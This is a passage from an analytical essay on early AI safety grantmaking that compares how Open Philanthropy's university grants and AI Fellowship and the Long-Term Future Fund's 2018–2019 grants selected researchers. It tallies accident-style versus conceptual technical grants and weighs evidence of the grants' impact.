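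Choosing people therefore allowed conceptual work, but the amount depended on the interests of the eligible researchers. Dewey believed that academic AI and machine learning already had researchers with the skills alignment needed. If only 2% of those researchers would choose a conceptual question even when free to work on anything, fifty grants made without regard to topic would produce one conceptual project on average.

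One of Open Philanthropy's main criteria, according to Dewey, was whether work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years. AI that arrived so soon would probably use something like existing methods, so it made sense to recruit people who understood those methods. The same assumption had counted against agent foundations in the review of MIRI.

### The doctoral fellows

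From 2018 Open Philanthropy also funded doctoral students directly, and it did choose them through an open competition. The Open Phil AI Fellowship offered up to five years of support, with a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for travel, equipment and other research costs (Bergal 2021). Staff selected students for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in the long-term effects of AI. Open Philanthropy gave the first fellows "a broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable.

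Open Philanthropy briefly described each fellow's research when it announced a class. The table sorts the first 25 fellows by those descriptions, which come from the 2018 announcement, *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) and *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020). "Safety topics" here means reliability, interpretability (understanding how a model works inside), learning what people want, and training systems to answer questions that people can't.

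| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Estimated cost | Safety topics | General AI research | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Over 180 | 7 | $1,245,000 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2019 | Over 175 | 8 | $2,325,000 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2020 | Over 380 | 10 | $2,300,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

About half of the fellows were already working on a safety topic. In the first class, Felix Berkenkamp studied safe exploration, the accident-related problem of how robots can learn without doing damage. Noam Brown, in the same class, had built a poker program that beat leading professionals. In the second class, Smitha Milli worked on inferring people's preferences when their behavior is not fully rational.

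None of the 25 descriptions mentions agent foundations or any other research whose main product would be a definition or an argument about advanced AI. This would be expected if selecting machine learning students also determined which problems were studied, but 25 is a small number. If 5% of the eligible students had been doing conceptual work, and staff had ignored topic, there would still be a 28% chance of selecting none of those students.

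The fellowship's suggested topics also leaned toward research on existing AI methods. In a version written in 2021 or later, Open Philanthropy encouraged students to propose other subjects, but said it had looked for promising research by imagining that developers would build powerful AI with the most common methods of the time. Most of its examples involved learning goals from people, reliability or interpretability. Students who thought future systems would need a new theory of reasoning could apply, but they would have had to reject that premise.

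### The case for building a field

Open Philanthropy's main defense is that it was funding people at least as much as results. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that much of the near-term aim was to get more people, especially those with strong technical backgrounds, thinking about how to reduce the risks. A larger field could be useful even if the first projects were not. He thought philanthropy was particularly good at this slow work because it can support a group steadily for years based on its leaders and mission.

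He also explained why the leaders should come from mainstream AI. Most of the organizations working on these risks had few people with substantial machine learning experience, and machine learning researchers had little incentive within their field to take an interest. Promoting lines of research that leading researchers did not support could also make the subject less respectable. Open Philanthropy hoped that Russell's center, which was well funded and based at a major university, would help establish AI safety within computer science. Open Philanthropy's early research on the history of philanthropy suggested that successful attempts to start a field very often included new academic centers.

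Dewey said in his 2017 talk that students need professors who can supervise them, professors need interested students, and both need workshops where they can meet others working on the same problems. Nobody wants to be first, so a funder can help by paying for all three at once. He thought this made sense even if advanced AI was coming soon, since doctoral students already had many of the necessary skills and only had to start applying them. If alignment turned out to be easy, little would be lost by having built the field.

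Karnofsky wrote that work on the known technical problems could help build a community, which would be difficult "in the absence of concrete technical challenges". New researchers need something they can finish and publish. If the purpose of a grant is to recruit them, a preference for tractable problems follows from the funder's goals and doesn't show that its selection rules were flawed. The test of the strategy is then whether those recruits later take on the harder questions.

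Another of Dewey's reasons for focusing on the size and quality of the field was that a funder that wants to affect the long-term future gets almost no feedback, whereas growth is at least "something to measure and track". Tracking growth is a sensible response, but it carries the same risk as counting papers, because it is much easier to count researchers than to tell whether they are working on the right problems.

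### Signs of influence

AI safety had gained some of the legitimacy Open Philanthropy wanted for it before the university grants began. When Open Philanthropy gave the Future of Life Institute $100,000 for general support in 2016, it credited the institute's 2015 conference in Puerto Rico with attracting prominent people who had not previously shown interest in AI safety. Many of them seemed to take the subject more seriously afterward.

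The evidence about government funding is also mostly from before 2017. The National Science Foundation official who ran the relevant program contacted Russell partly because of an open letter that followed the conference. Open Philanthropy did not know whether the grant competition had played any part. It suspected that the competition was linked to a DARPA program on making AI explain its decisions, but had no specific evidence. It concluded that academics like Russell had somewhat more influence on such agencies than it had thought. That supports funding well-known professors, though Russell had this influence before he had a center.

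In 2016 Open Philanthropy made one prediction that could have tested its judgment. It gave a 50% chance that, two years later, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant advisors would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy did not announce a result alongside the later grants, but in 2021 it renewed its support for another five years. The renewal, now worth $11,955,246, is more than twice the original grant.

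Other laboratories also received more money. Open Philanthropy gave Liang's group $1.5 million over three years and later gave Mila $2 million over two. These decisions show that staff were satisfied, but they are a weak measure of impact because the same organization chose the grantees and judged the results. Looking back on 2017, Open Philanthropy saw "hints of impact" in criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, which it called its most mature and near-term causes. It did not include AI safety, which is unsurprising because those grants were only a year or two old and were meant to take much longer to show results.

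Liang's later work suggests that the problems he studied changed with the technology but remained measurable. According to Longterm Wiki, Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to his project Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, which runs many tests of language models' capabilities, safety and fairness. Dragan's laboratory studies how AI agents can work with and around people. It received another $775,000 in 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025). Both lines of research have clear uses outside AI safety.

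Dan Hendrycks, a 2020 fellow, co-founded the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote "Safetywashing", which argued that empirical measurement should replace alignment theory. Ethan Perez, also a 2020 fellow, later did safety research at Anthropic. Noam Brown, another fellow, joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before they answer. Aidan Gomez became a fellow in 2019, the same year he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models.

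There are also early signs that the researchers Open Philanthropy funded were training one another, as it had wanted. Two years after the first fellows were chosen, one of them, Chris Maddison, was supervising a member of the 2020 class. Four of the first 25 fellows had an advisor who held one of the university grants, and two others had earlier worked with professors at Mila.

### What the grants can't take credit for

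The field has grown considerably since these grants began. At the end of 2016, the largest technical safety group in the world had seven research fellows. By one 2025 estimate, there are about 600 full-time-equivalent technical AI safety researchers, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 people in non-technical work such as policy, up from about 100.

Few of these people can have come directly from the fellowship. Its five classes from 2018 to 2022 had 40 members in total and cost about $8.7 million. If all 40 now worked full time on technical safety, they would be about 7% of the 600. Students from the funded laboratories would add to that, but the defense depends mainly on indirect effects, such as fellows training other students or a center making the subject respectable for people who never receive a grant.

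Those effects are hard to separate from other developments in AI. A student who began a five-year fellowship in 2018 would normally have finished around 2023, just after ChatGPT drew worldwide attention to AI and while companies were hiring safety researchers. Bengio became one of the best-known scientists warning about advanced AI in 2023, six years after his grant. The grant may have kept him in touch with the subject, but ChatGPT's release better explains the timing.

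Comparing the fellows with the finalists who narrowly missed out could help show whether the fellowship led people to work on safety. According to Open Philanthropy, more than 1,100 people applied for the 29 places in the first four classes, including 397 for the four places in 2021. Many of those finalists must have been nearly as strong as the fellows. If the fellows are now much more likely to work on safety than the finalists, the money or the community probably made a difference. If the two groups have followed similar paths, Open Philanthropy mainly spotted people who were already heading that way.

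Growth can also lower a field's standards. If the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, at least half of those working in 2025 had joined within the previous three years, and more than half if anyone left. Experienced researchers then have less time for each newcomer. People learn what counts as good work from those around them, which for most of these recruits means machine learning researchers, who recognize a higher benchmark score as a result but usually not a clearer question. Karnofsky recognized part of this danger when he wrote that supporting a growing field works best if its members do good and plausibly useful work.

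A small field also has trouble keeping up standards, because it has few potential reviewers. They were scarce when Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's work. Adding researchers helps less if they all have the same training, which is a reason for a field-building program to also recruit some philosophers and logicians.

The other main objection is that funding machine learning researchers may speed up AI progress. The fellows' own descriptions of their work give this some support. Gomez was looking for ways to scale single neural networks toward trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and two members of the 2020 class were trying to make training cheaper or faster. An audience member asked Dewey whether AI progress should be slowed until the safety field had matured. He replied that so much money was already going into AI that Open Philanthropy had no good way to affect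 the speed, and that safety researchers often need fairly capable systems to work on.

His first point is persuasive for the fellowship, which cost about $235,000 for each of the first 25 students while the industry was spending billions. Most students this strong would have found other funding, so their technical work would probably have gone ahead anyway. But the same argument limits how much credit the fellowship can get for safety research. If Gomez would have worked on large networks without the money, many of the students working on reliability would have continued without it too. The fellowship is more likely to have made a difference by introducing people to one another and encouraging them to consider certain questions, which could have led a student toward safety research or toward a job building more capable AI.

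## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to independent researchers

Open Philanthropy's university grants went to people who already had a laboratory or a place on a doctoral program, while the Long-Term Future Fund gave much smaller sums, often to people who had neither. From late 2018, a handful of volunteers chose the fund's grants without an outside panel. If specialist panels were keeping conceptual work out of other programs, this fund should have supported more of it than those programs did.

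### Complaints about rare payouts

The fund began as one of four the Centre for Effective Altruism ran for donors who wanted someone else to decide where their money would do the most good. Its first manager was Nick Beckstead, who also investigated grants for Open Philanthropy. According to Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Beckstead made two rounds of grants, mostly to established organizations, and gave little explanation for them.

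Donors also waited a long time for those rounds. In January 2018, Henry Stanley pointed out in *EA Funds hands out money very infrequently* that the fund had $348,167 unallocated and that the four funds together held about $1.1 million. The Centre for Effective Altruism told him that managers had wide discretion over timing and tended to pay out large amounts at long intervals, and that it might reconsider this. Some organizations in the movement had said that a donation was worth 12% less to them if it arrived a year later. At that rate, holding $348,167 for a year cost the equivalent of about $42,000, more than the fund later gave any independent researcher for conceptual work.

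Some donors had also expected the fund to look for new projects. Others replied that its description had named established groups, including the Future of Life Institute, and had left the choice to Beckstead. His main job, at Open Philanthropy, probably made small grants less attractive. Open Philanthropy could pay for any project he found that was large enough to justify a careful investigation. That left the fund with small projects, which take the most time to assess for each dollar spent.

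### Four rounds under a new team

By November 2018 a team had replaced him. Its members included Alex Zhu, Helen Toner, Matt Wage and Oliver Habryka, who worked on the online forum LessWrong. They explained their choices at much greater length and gave more of the money to speculative projects.

| Round | Total | Grants | Largest grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | $95,500 | 5 | MIRI, $40,000 |
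| April 2019 | $875,150 | 21 | Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning, $150,000 |
| August 2019 | $415,697 | 13 | Jess Whittlestone, for AI policy research, $75,080 |
| November 2019 | $466,000 | 15 | Sam Hilton, for work on future generations in UK politics, $62,000 |

The 54 grants came to about $1.85 million, less than Open Philanthropy's 2019 award to MIRI alone. Only part of it paid for technical AI research. The fund also supported forecasting websites, biosecurity studies and fiction about existential risk. (For the last round it gives a second total of $471,000, but the grants it lists add up to $466,000.)

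The Long-Term Future Fund's team rushed its first round to finish before the season when most donors give. According to the fund's *November 2018* (2018), it received more than 50 applications from smaller projects and would have been interested in giving them about $250,000, but it gave them $45,500. The fund had only about $120,000 available, and it left some of that unspent because its members lacked the time to evaluate several promising applications.

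Habryka's forum post announcing the April 2019 round gives a total of $923,150, which is $48,000 more than the fund paid. He published it before the Centre for Effective Altruism had checked the recommendations, and the fund did not make two of the grants. One was $20,000 for a project to prevent burnout, which did not meet the legal requirements for a grant to an individual. The team recommended a revised version in the next round, but the Centre considered it outside the fund's scope. The other was $28,000 to give contestants at mathematics olympiads copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan-fiction novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky that teaches scientific reasoning. Private donors paid for both projects.

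### How the team chose in April 2019

The fund's call for applications was open for about a month, and the team reopened it for two weeks after an unexpected donation of about $715,000. The team recommended 23 of roughly 100 applications. That success rate was nearly twice the Future of Life Institute's in 2015 and about four times the institute's in 2018. In the model of noisy evaluation, conceptual proposals are at less of a disadvantage when the funder is less selective.

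At first the members voted on the applications and compared the scores. Habryka said many of the highest scores went to projects that everyone thought were vaguely a good idea but nobody was necessarily excited about. The members then tried a system that gave more weight to individual enthusiasm. Each member could allocate 15% of the budget largely at their own discretion, unless another member vetoed the grant. Each also proposed how to spend 45% of the budget, and the team added up those proposals until the money ran out. If the budget was about $923,000, one member's 15% would have been about $138,000, enough for four independent researchers at $30,000 each.

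The second voting system added one grant and removed another, although it should have protected unusual proposals that only one member understood. Most of the grants would have gone ahead under either system, so the choice of voting rule explains little about who won. This also weakens Wang's finding about lone champions as a criticism of the fund.

The fund member most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote the explanation for it, so the published reasons present the case in favor and leave out most of what the other members thought.

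### Three grants for deconfusion research

Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three people doing deconfusion research. One of them, Nikhil Kunapuli, wanted to use theoretical biology to study safe exploration and distributional shift, two of the five accident-style problems. He began his application by asking why most mutations neither kill the organism nor bring down the ecosystem, when a random change might be expected to wreck a genome with tens of thousands of interacting genes or an ecosystem with billions of organisms. Explaining how living things try out new forms so safely might clarify what safe exploration means for a machine. A tally of grants by topic would count this as work on accidents, although he was trying to produce a clearer concept.

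Anand Srinivasan, Zhu's former business partner, was looking for a way to prove what an AI system can represent. Zhu thought such proofs were needed because researchers' intuitions about which systems are safe are unreliable, and because competition encourages developers to rationalize releasing a system.

David Girardo was using several branches of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience to look for the basic elements that a mind needs to represent layers of abstraction. Zhu's five-sentence explanation of the grant would have given most readers little idea of what the research involved.

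Zhu based his case largely on his own conversations with the three. He also noted that Kunapuli had spent a summer at a complex systems institute, that Srinivasan had managed six engineers, and that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of MIRI, one of the researchers behind logical induction, had recommended Girardo. He did not cite any earlier AI safety papers by the three or list anything they had promised to deliver. All three would probably have struggled to meet the Future of Life Institute's criteria, which covered qualifications and feasibility.

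The Long-Term Future Fund did not say what the MIRI researchers assessing the work would look for, or what would happen if they judged it poor. They were probably among the people best able to judge it. They also had a stake in this style of research, so their approval would not have convinced anyone who doubted MIRI's approach. Open Philanthropy had the opposite problem in 2016, when its advisors favored machine learning. MIRI itself received $50,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in the same round.

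### Alex Turner and impact measures

Alex Turner, a third-year doctoral student in computer science, had devised a new impact measure. Earlier ones compared states of the world, which raises the question of which changes matter. His method, attainable utility preservation, instead compares what the machine is able to achieve. The designer gives the machine some extra goals besides its task. For each possible action, the machine estimates how well it could pursue those goals after acting and how well it could pursue them after doing nothing. It then scores the action:

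score = task reward − λ × average change in ability

Here λ controls how cautious the machine is, and a gain in ability counts the same as a loss. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 3 points for a fast route that breaks a vase and 2 points for a slower one. Its extra goals are arranging flowers and reaching the far door. Breaking the vase lowers its ability to arrange flowers from 10 to 0 and does not affect its ability to reach the door, so the average change is 5. With λ set to 1, the fast route scores −2 and the slow route 2. Because gains count too, the penalty also discourages the machine from seizing resources that would help with almost any goal. Turner wanted a machine whose goal was making paperclips to produce only a few thousand.

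Habryka recommended $30,000 for Turner even though he thought impact measures were very unlikely to produce much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment. He also worried that the work could draw attention away from better approaches and introduce dubious philosophical assumptions into the field.

Turner's way of working impressed Habryka. Turner had read and publicly reviewed many mathematics textbooks, asked for criticism early, and started on an open problem before he had finished studying the background. He had quickly made new contributions and was collaborating with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka also asked researchers he trusted about the work, and several were excited about it. He thought that without their support he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one that large.

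This grant suggests that the fund did not simply prefer measurable problems. It is easier to run experiments on impact measures than on most alignment theory, yet a fund manager had to overcome his doubts to pay for research on them. The grant also shows that the fund's judgments were less personal than they look. Habryka deferred to specialists, as a conventional funder would, but he chose them himself and did not name them.

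### Conceptual grants in the later rounds

Later that year, the Long-Term Future Fund supported four more independent researchers doing conceptual work. In the fund's *August 2019* (2019), Zhu recommended Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was using abstract mathematics to study self-reference, and Alexander Siegenfeld, an MIT physics student who wanted better ways to describe a complex system at several scales at once.

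In the November round, Habryka (2019) recommended a grant to John Wentworth, who later wrote a critique of how the field chooses its problems. Wentworth was working on a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about. People can predict how a gas will behave from its temperature and pressure without tracking every molecule, and a theory of abstraction would explain when such summaries work. Wentworth planned to test his ideas on real-world systems so that he would find out quickly when they failed.

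Daniel Demski received a grant for work on agent foundations. A standard theorem in decision theory shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules acts as if maximizing the expected value of some quantity. Demski and his collaborators hoped to reach a similar result with fewer rules. They would start from an agent's preferences in each possible situation and work out the probabilities and values they implied.

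| Researcher | Round | Award | Main evidence the managers cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikhil Kunapuli | April | $30,000 | Conversations with Zhu |
| Anand Srinivasan | April | $30,000 | Conversations with Zhu |
| David Girardo | April | $30,000 | Conversations with Zhu, recommendation from a MIRI researcher |
| Alex Turner | April | $30,000 | Public writing, other researchers' endorsements |
| Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel | August | $30,000 | Conversations with Zhu, internship offer from MIRI |
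| Alexander Siegenfeld | August | $20,000 | Zhu's impressions, recommendation from a MIRI researcher |
| John Wentworth | November | $30,000 | Public writing, other researchers' testimonials |
| Daniel Demski | November | $30,000 | Work at MIRI's summer programs, testimonials |

These eight grants came to $230,000, or 12% of the money in the four rounds. Including the $90,000 the fund gave MIRI, which could spend it on anything, raises the share to 17%. Leaving out Turner, whose work is a borderline case, lowers each share by less than two percentage points.

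The fund's grant descriptions don't show any individual receiving a grant mainly to run experiments on an accident-style problem. People who planned practical machine learning work, such as Joar Skalse, mostly wanted money to learn the methods. The fund's grants to individuals for technical research therefore went mostly to conceptual work.

This may reflect who applied more than what the managers preferred. A student with a strong plan for experiments could seek much more than $30,000 from a university or Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Habryka wrote in August that he mostly had to choose from an established pool. He often backed a project because it was one of the few available of a kind he considered important, even if it fell well short of his ideal. The fund did not publish a list of rejected applicants, so outsiders can't compare the success rates of conceptual and experimental proposals.

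The grants also depended heavily on MIRI's opinion. MIRI had trained, recommended or offered an internship to five of the eight recipients, and its researchers were to assess the work of two others. A conceptual researcher whom nobody at MIRI knew or liked may have been little more likely to get a grant from the fund than from a conventional funder.

### Objections to the April grants

Of the three main objections raised by readers of Habryka's forum post, the most persistent was about personal networks. Habryka had said that he turned down some good plans because he couldn't assess the applicant without spending a lot of time, which probably explained why people the team already knew did well. One reader called this very unfortunate. Others suggested judging proposals without names attached, sending them to outside reviewers, or paying staff to help evaluate them.

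Habryka replied that he had never dealt directly with about six of the 14 grantees he wrote about. He relied on references from people he trusted and on what applicants had written in public. The Centre for Effective Altruism had chosen the fund's five members partly because their networks did not overlap. Properly vetting a stranger would take another five to ten hours, and doing so for every promising applicant would add 250 to 500 hours to a round that had already taken about 80 hours. Without those checks, he expected the average grant to a stranger to do more harm than good.

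One reader thought that two people working full time for a month was a reasonable amount of work for distributing nearly $1 million. Habryka agreed that the field needed more people who could evaluate grants, but thought that few people with the right judgment were free to do it. His reply explains why the fund relied on networks, but the drawback remains that a fund can learn a lot from references about people its contacts know, but very little about anyone else. This difference may matter more for conceptual work than for experiments, because a stranger's conceptual proposal is particularly hard to judge.

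The second objection was that some grantees had weak records or vague plans. One reader argued that the olympiad books did not meet effective altruism's standard of evidence. Habryka answered that funders should back whatever they think will be most effective, even when they can't easily communicate the evidence, and then work to explain their reasons. In the fund's report on the round, he wrote that some grants had more publicly defensible arguments than the ones he gave, but that he had tried to describe what actually drove his decisions.

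Readers said little about the deconfusion grants. One reader reviewed the discussion and found repeated, unresolved objections to four recommendations, worth $138,000 in total, for the books, a forecasting website, and two people without a specific project. Another thought the fund should expect more concrete evidence from people with years of experience, but saw value in supporting newcomers, as many of Zhu's grants did. The deconfusion grants may also have drawn little criticism because few readers could judge them, while any reader could form an opinion on the $28,000 book order.

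The third objection was that nobody had a clear plan for checking results. Habryka said proper follow-up would take more time than the members had. He expected to examine past grants when grantees applied again, since the result would then affect a real decision. That would miss grantees who never reapplied, including those who produced nothing and those who did well and found money elsewhere.

### Sempere's evaluation

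Sempere did some of this checking in 2021, at least two years after the grants. He searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum for each grantee from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. He then judged whether the grant had achieved its purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
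| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere left out five other grants worth $195,000 because he saw a conflict of interest. He put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found intuitively disappointing but thought might be right for hits-based giving. His table implies a higher rate. Eleven of the 23 grants, with 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. The success rate is 48% if the six unclear grants all failed and 74% if they all succeeded.

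These categories compare results with expectations, so they don't show how much good the grants did. A modest project that went to plan counts as a success, though an ambitious one that fell short may have done more good. The share of successes is also a poor test of a fund that hopes for a few enormous ones, because one grant could account for most of the fund's value.

The method works best when output is easy to count. One of the two verdicts Sempere published was on Robert Miles, who had received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views before the grant and 107,000 in the two years after, so Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected. Even here, he could not tell whether the videos had led anyone to do useful research.

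A year of thinking may leave no such trace. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of online information as a sign of failure. When he followed up on some of the grants, he found that the recipients had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to understand. An evaluator who only searched online would have underrated those grants, and deconfusion research is especially likely to be underrated in this way.

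### What the conceptual grants produced

Sempere kept most of his verdicts private to avoid embarrassing people who had taken reasonable risks. The two he published concern Miles's videos and a community center in Moscow, so readers can't tell from his evaluation whether conceptual grants did better or worse than the rest. In reply to a question, he said that individual researchers had mostly done visibly well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have had less definite plans. He added that he might be calling those plans indefinite because they had failed.

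Turner has the clearest published result. "Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments", a 2020 paper on which he was lead author, tested his penalty in larger simulated worlds. The fund had taken a chance on him because of how he worked, and he later ran experiments on an accident-style problem. The fund deserves only part of the credit, because Turner had developed the idea before he applied and had asked for as little as one term of support.

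Turner's paper also shows that conceptual grants can lead to measurable work without pressure from the funder. He was a doctoral student and had told the fund that he wanted publishable material for his thesis. Siegenfeld, another doctoral student, also planned a paper, and both needed publications for their careers.

### Whether short grants pushed people toward quick results

Most of the conceptual grants were large enough to support one person for about a year, though Turner's request could have covered a much shorter period. The fund expected its grant to Gietelink Oldenziel to last about 18 months. In the earlier model, extending support from 12 to 18 months raises a slow project's chance of producing its result only from 18% to 26%.

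Habryka wrote, in explaining a grant to the AI forecasting researcher Tegan McCaslin, that people without savings go into "an emergency mode" in which they optimize everything for short-term income. He wanted her to have time to find the right place to work, but said that if she applied again in six months, he would read much more of her output before deciding.

McCaslin applied again and received $40,000 in November. By then she had sent the fund early drafts of her research and had good references from people she had worked with. She did not have to publish anything first. A conceptual researcher could probably have met the same standard with a set of notes, as long as someone the managers trusted thought the notes were good.

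The fund imposed few conditions that would have forced quick results. Grantees only had to spend the money on their project in some way, and Habryka did not want his own hopes for a grant to restrict them. Demski planned to spend his first few months finishing a paper, but it was on the foundations of decision theory, so he would still be doing conceptual work. Wentworth wanted quick feedback for scientific reasons.

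Researchers were more likely to face pressure to make their work easy to evaluate later, when they sought money from larger funders. In a discussion of the November round, Habryka wrote that the fund should support larger projects until they had enough traction for funders such as Open Philanthropy to evaluate them more easily. He thought small projects were particularly short of money because the big funders concentrated on organizations. This division of labor is sensible, but a conceptual researcher who outgrew the fund would still have to persuade the kind of reviewers who had been unimpressed by MIRI's papers in 2016.

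### The fund since 2019

The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 between March 2022 and March 2023. Its departing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that it had not stayed fast and reliable as it grew, and accepted a fair share of the blame. Half of the applicants between January 2022 and April 2023 heard back within 29 days, but a small number waited a very long time. Someone living on a one-year grant may have to take another job if the decision on their next grant comes late.

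The fund still supports early-stage technical researchers outside the major AI companies and people moving into the field. In a more recent appeal for donations, one of its managers also stressed its independence from those companies. The manager estimated that $1 million pays for about ten years of one person's work, or about $100,000 a year, which is more than three times what most of the conceptual researchers received in 2019.

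## How the programs' rules and portfolios compare

| Program | Who decided | What they looked for | Open call | Size and length | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Outside reviewers and a panel of scientists | Benefit per dollar, judged on eight criteria | Yes | $20,000 to $342,727 per research project, up to 3 years, renewed yearly | Papers, software or events, listed by year |
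| Future of Life Institute, 2018 | The same | The same, plus a link to AGI | Yes | $78,289 to $276,000, renewed yearly | The same |
| Open Philanthropy, support for MIRI | Staff and advisors, then a committee from 2019 | Value of the research and of the organization | No | $500,000 to $7.7 million, 1 to 3 years | None set |
| Open Philanthropy, university grants | Staff, advised by AI researchers | Strong researchers with an interest in the risks | No | $1.1 million to $5.6 million, 3 to 5 years | None scheduled |
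| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Staff | Academic excellence, careful reasoning, interest in long-term effects | Yes | About $235,000 each, up to 5 years | Research of the fellow's choice |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2018 and 2019 | Volunteer fund managers | Promising people and ideas, backed by references | Yes | $10,000 to $50,000 for technical work, often about a year | Work on the project |

The first program was the most crowded. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), 300 researchers asked for $105 million, and 16 people reviewed grants. The institute spent $2.9 million that year, of which at most 2%, or $58,000, went to peer review. That is less than 1% of the money it awarded, excluding any unpaid time. Ten of the 32 research projects received less than $100,000, the approximate minimum the institute had advertised.

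### A tally of the technical grants

None of the funders sorted its awards into accident-style and conceptual work, so counting them requires a rule and some judgment. The count here covers the 2015 competition and the Long-Term Future Fund's four rounds of 2018 and 2019. It includes grants for research on how AI systems reason, learn or behave, and for training in such research.

Of the 37 awards from 2015, 25 went to technical projects and 12 went to policy, strategy, law, economics, forecasting, education and events. One of the 12 paid Owen Cotton-Barratt $119,670 to study how to divide money between near-term and long-term safety work. The Future of Life Institute had expected to spend about half the money on computer science and 15% on education, but the technical projects received 60%, and education and events received 7%.

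The rule has three parts:

- A grant is accident-style if its description names a failure that people can measure in existing machine learning systems and promises a way to detect or prevent it.
- It is conceptual if its main product is a definition, a formal framework or an argument about advanced AI.
- It is unclear if it fits both descriptions or neither, or if the description says too little.

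The product decides the category, not the subject. Nikhil Kunapuli's study of safe exploration is therefore conceptual.

| Category | 2015 competition | Long-Term Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Accident-style | Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Weld, Ziebart ($1,161,049) | None |
| Conceptual | Fallenstein, Ramana Kumar, Selman, Weller ($361,700) | Daniel Demski, Gietelink Oldenziel, Girardo, Kunapuli, Siegenfeld, Srinivasan, Wentworth ($200,000) |
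| Unclear, but closer to accident-style | Aiken, Evans, Ouyang, Platzer, Rubinstein, Veloso, Wellman ($1,126,307) | Collman, Lummis, Ought twice ($80,000) |
| Unclear, but closer to conceptual | Christiano, Herd, Parkes, Russell, Steunebrink ($887,777) | MIRI twice, Turner ($120,000) |
| Unclear, and close to neither | Conitzer, Rossi, Sotala ($495,000) | Kovařík, Lynn, Skalse ($76,000) |

Fuxin Li wanted to predict when an image-recognition network would be wrong, so that a robot could avoid acting on a bad guess. Bart Selman proposed to use computational complexity theory, which studies how much computing a problem requires, to predict whether and how fast AI could reach superhuman thinking. Others can test Li's method on existing networks, but Selman's argument is about machines that do not exist.

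Stuart Russell's project on value alignment is harder to classify because it combined a mathematical framework with experiments. The tally lists it as unclear but closer to conceptual, because the experiments depended on the framework. This classification matters a good deal because his $342,727 award was the largest to any research project that year.

Benjamin Rubinstein planned software to measure how easily an attacker could fool a learning system or corrupt its training data. The project's classification is unclear, but it is closer to accident-style because it addresses a weakness that researchers can measure in current systems. It doesn't fit fully because an attacker causes the harm on purpose, whereas accidents are unintended.

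Joar Skalse asked the Long-Term Future Fund for $10,000 to learn machine learning, which sounds like preparation for experiments. Oliver Habryka recommended the grant largely because Skalse had co-written a conceptual paper on what happens when training produces a system that pursues its own objective. Because the grant paid for practical skills but Habryka hoped it would lead to more conceptual work of that kind, it falls between the experimental and conceptual grants in the tally.

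Several other descriptions have too little detail to settle how the grants should be classified. The tally sorts Andre Platzer's and Francesca Rossi's 2015 projects by title alone. Vojtěch Kovařík received $43,000 to spend a year moving from mathematics and game theory into AI safety, without a fixed topic. MIRI and Ought, a nonprofit that tries to use alignment ideas in real applications, both received general support.

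Each range below therefore starts with the clear cases and ends with those plus the unclear grants that come closer to the category.

| Share of technical grants | 2015 competition (25 grants, $4.03 million) | Long-Term Future Fund (17 grants, $476,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Accident-style, by number | 24% to 52% | 0% to 24% |
| Accident-style, by money | 29% to 57% | 0% to 17% |
| Conceptual, by number | 16% to 36% | 41% to 59% |
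| Conceptual, by money | 9% to 31% | 42% to 67% |

In the 2015 competition, accident-style work received more grants and more money than conceptual work, whichever end of the ranges is used. The gap is wider in money because three of the four clearly conceptual projects received $50,000 or less. The panel was evidently willing to give a conceptual project a large grant, since the fourth, Benja Fallenstein's at MIRI, received $250,000, as much as Stefano Ermon's and nearly as much as Percy Liang's.

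The fund's portfolio was more conceptual than the institute's on both measures. This holds even if side effects and impact measures, which are borderline topics, are classified differently. If Daniel Weld's project on side effects counts as conceptual, the institute's range rises to between 20% and 40% of grants, still just below the fund's lowest figure of 41%. The result would not hold in the less plausible case that all 15 unclear projects from 2015 were conceptual, which would raise the institute's share to 76%.

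Shares also don't show the difference in scale. The institute's competition, which was modeled on the big science agencies, paid between about $360,000 and $1.25 million for conceptual research in 2015. The informal fund paid less, between $200,000 and $320,000 in its four rounds.

### What the tally leaves open

A tally of winners can't separate what the judges selected from what researchers submitted. Suppose 200 of the 2015 applicants proposed technical work. Twenty-five of them won, and four of the winners were clearly conceptual.

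| Conceptual proposals submitted | Their success rate | Success rate of the other technical proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 11% |
| 32 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 80 | 5% | 17.5% |

The list of winners would be the same whether the panel favored conceptual work, was neutral, or favored other kinds of work. Determining which is true would require the unpublished rejections, and a difference of a few dozen applications would be enough to change the conclusion.

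The fund's figures have the same weakness. People who knew that its managers liked conceptual research had more reason to apply with it.

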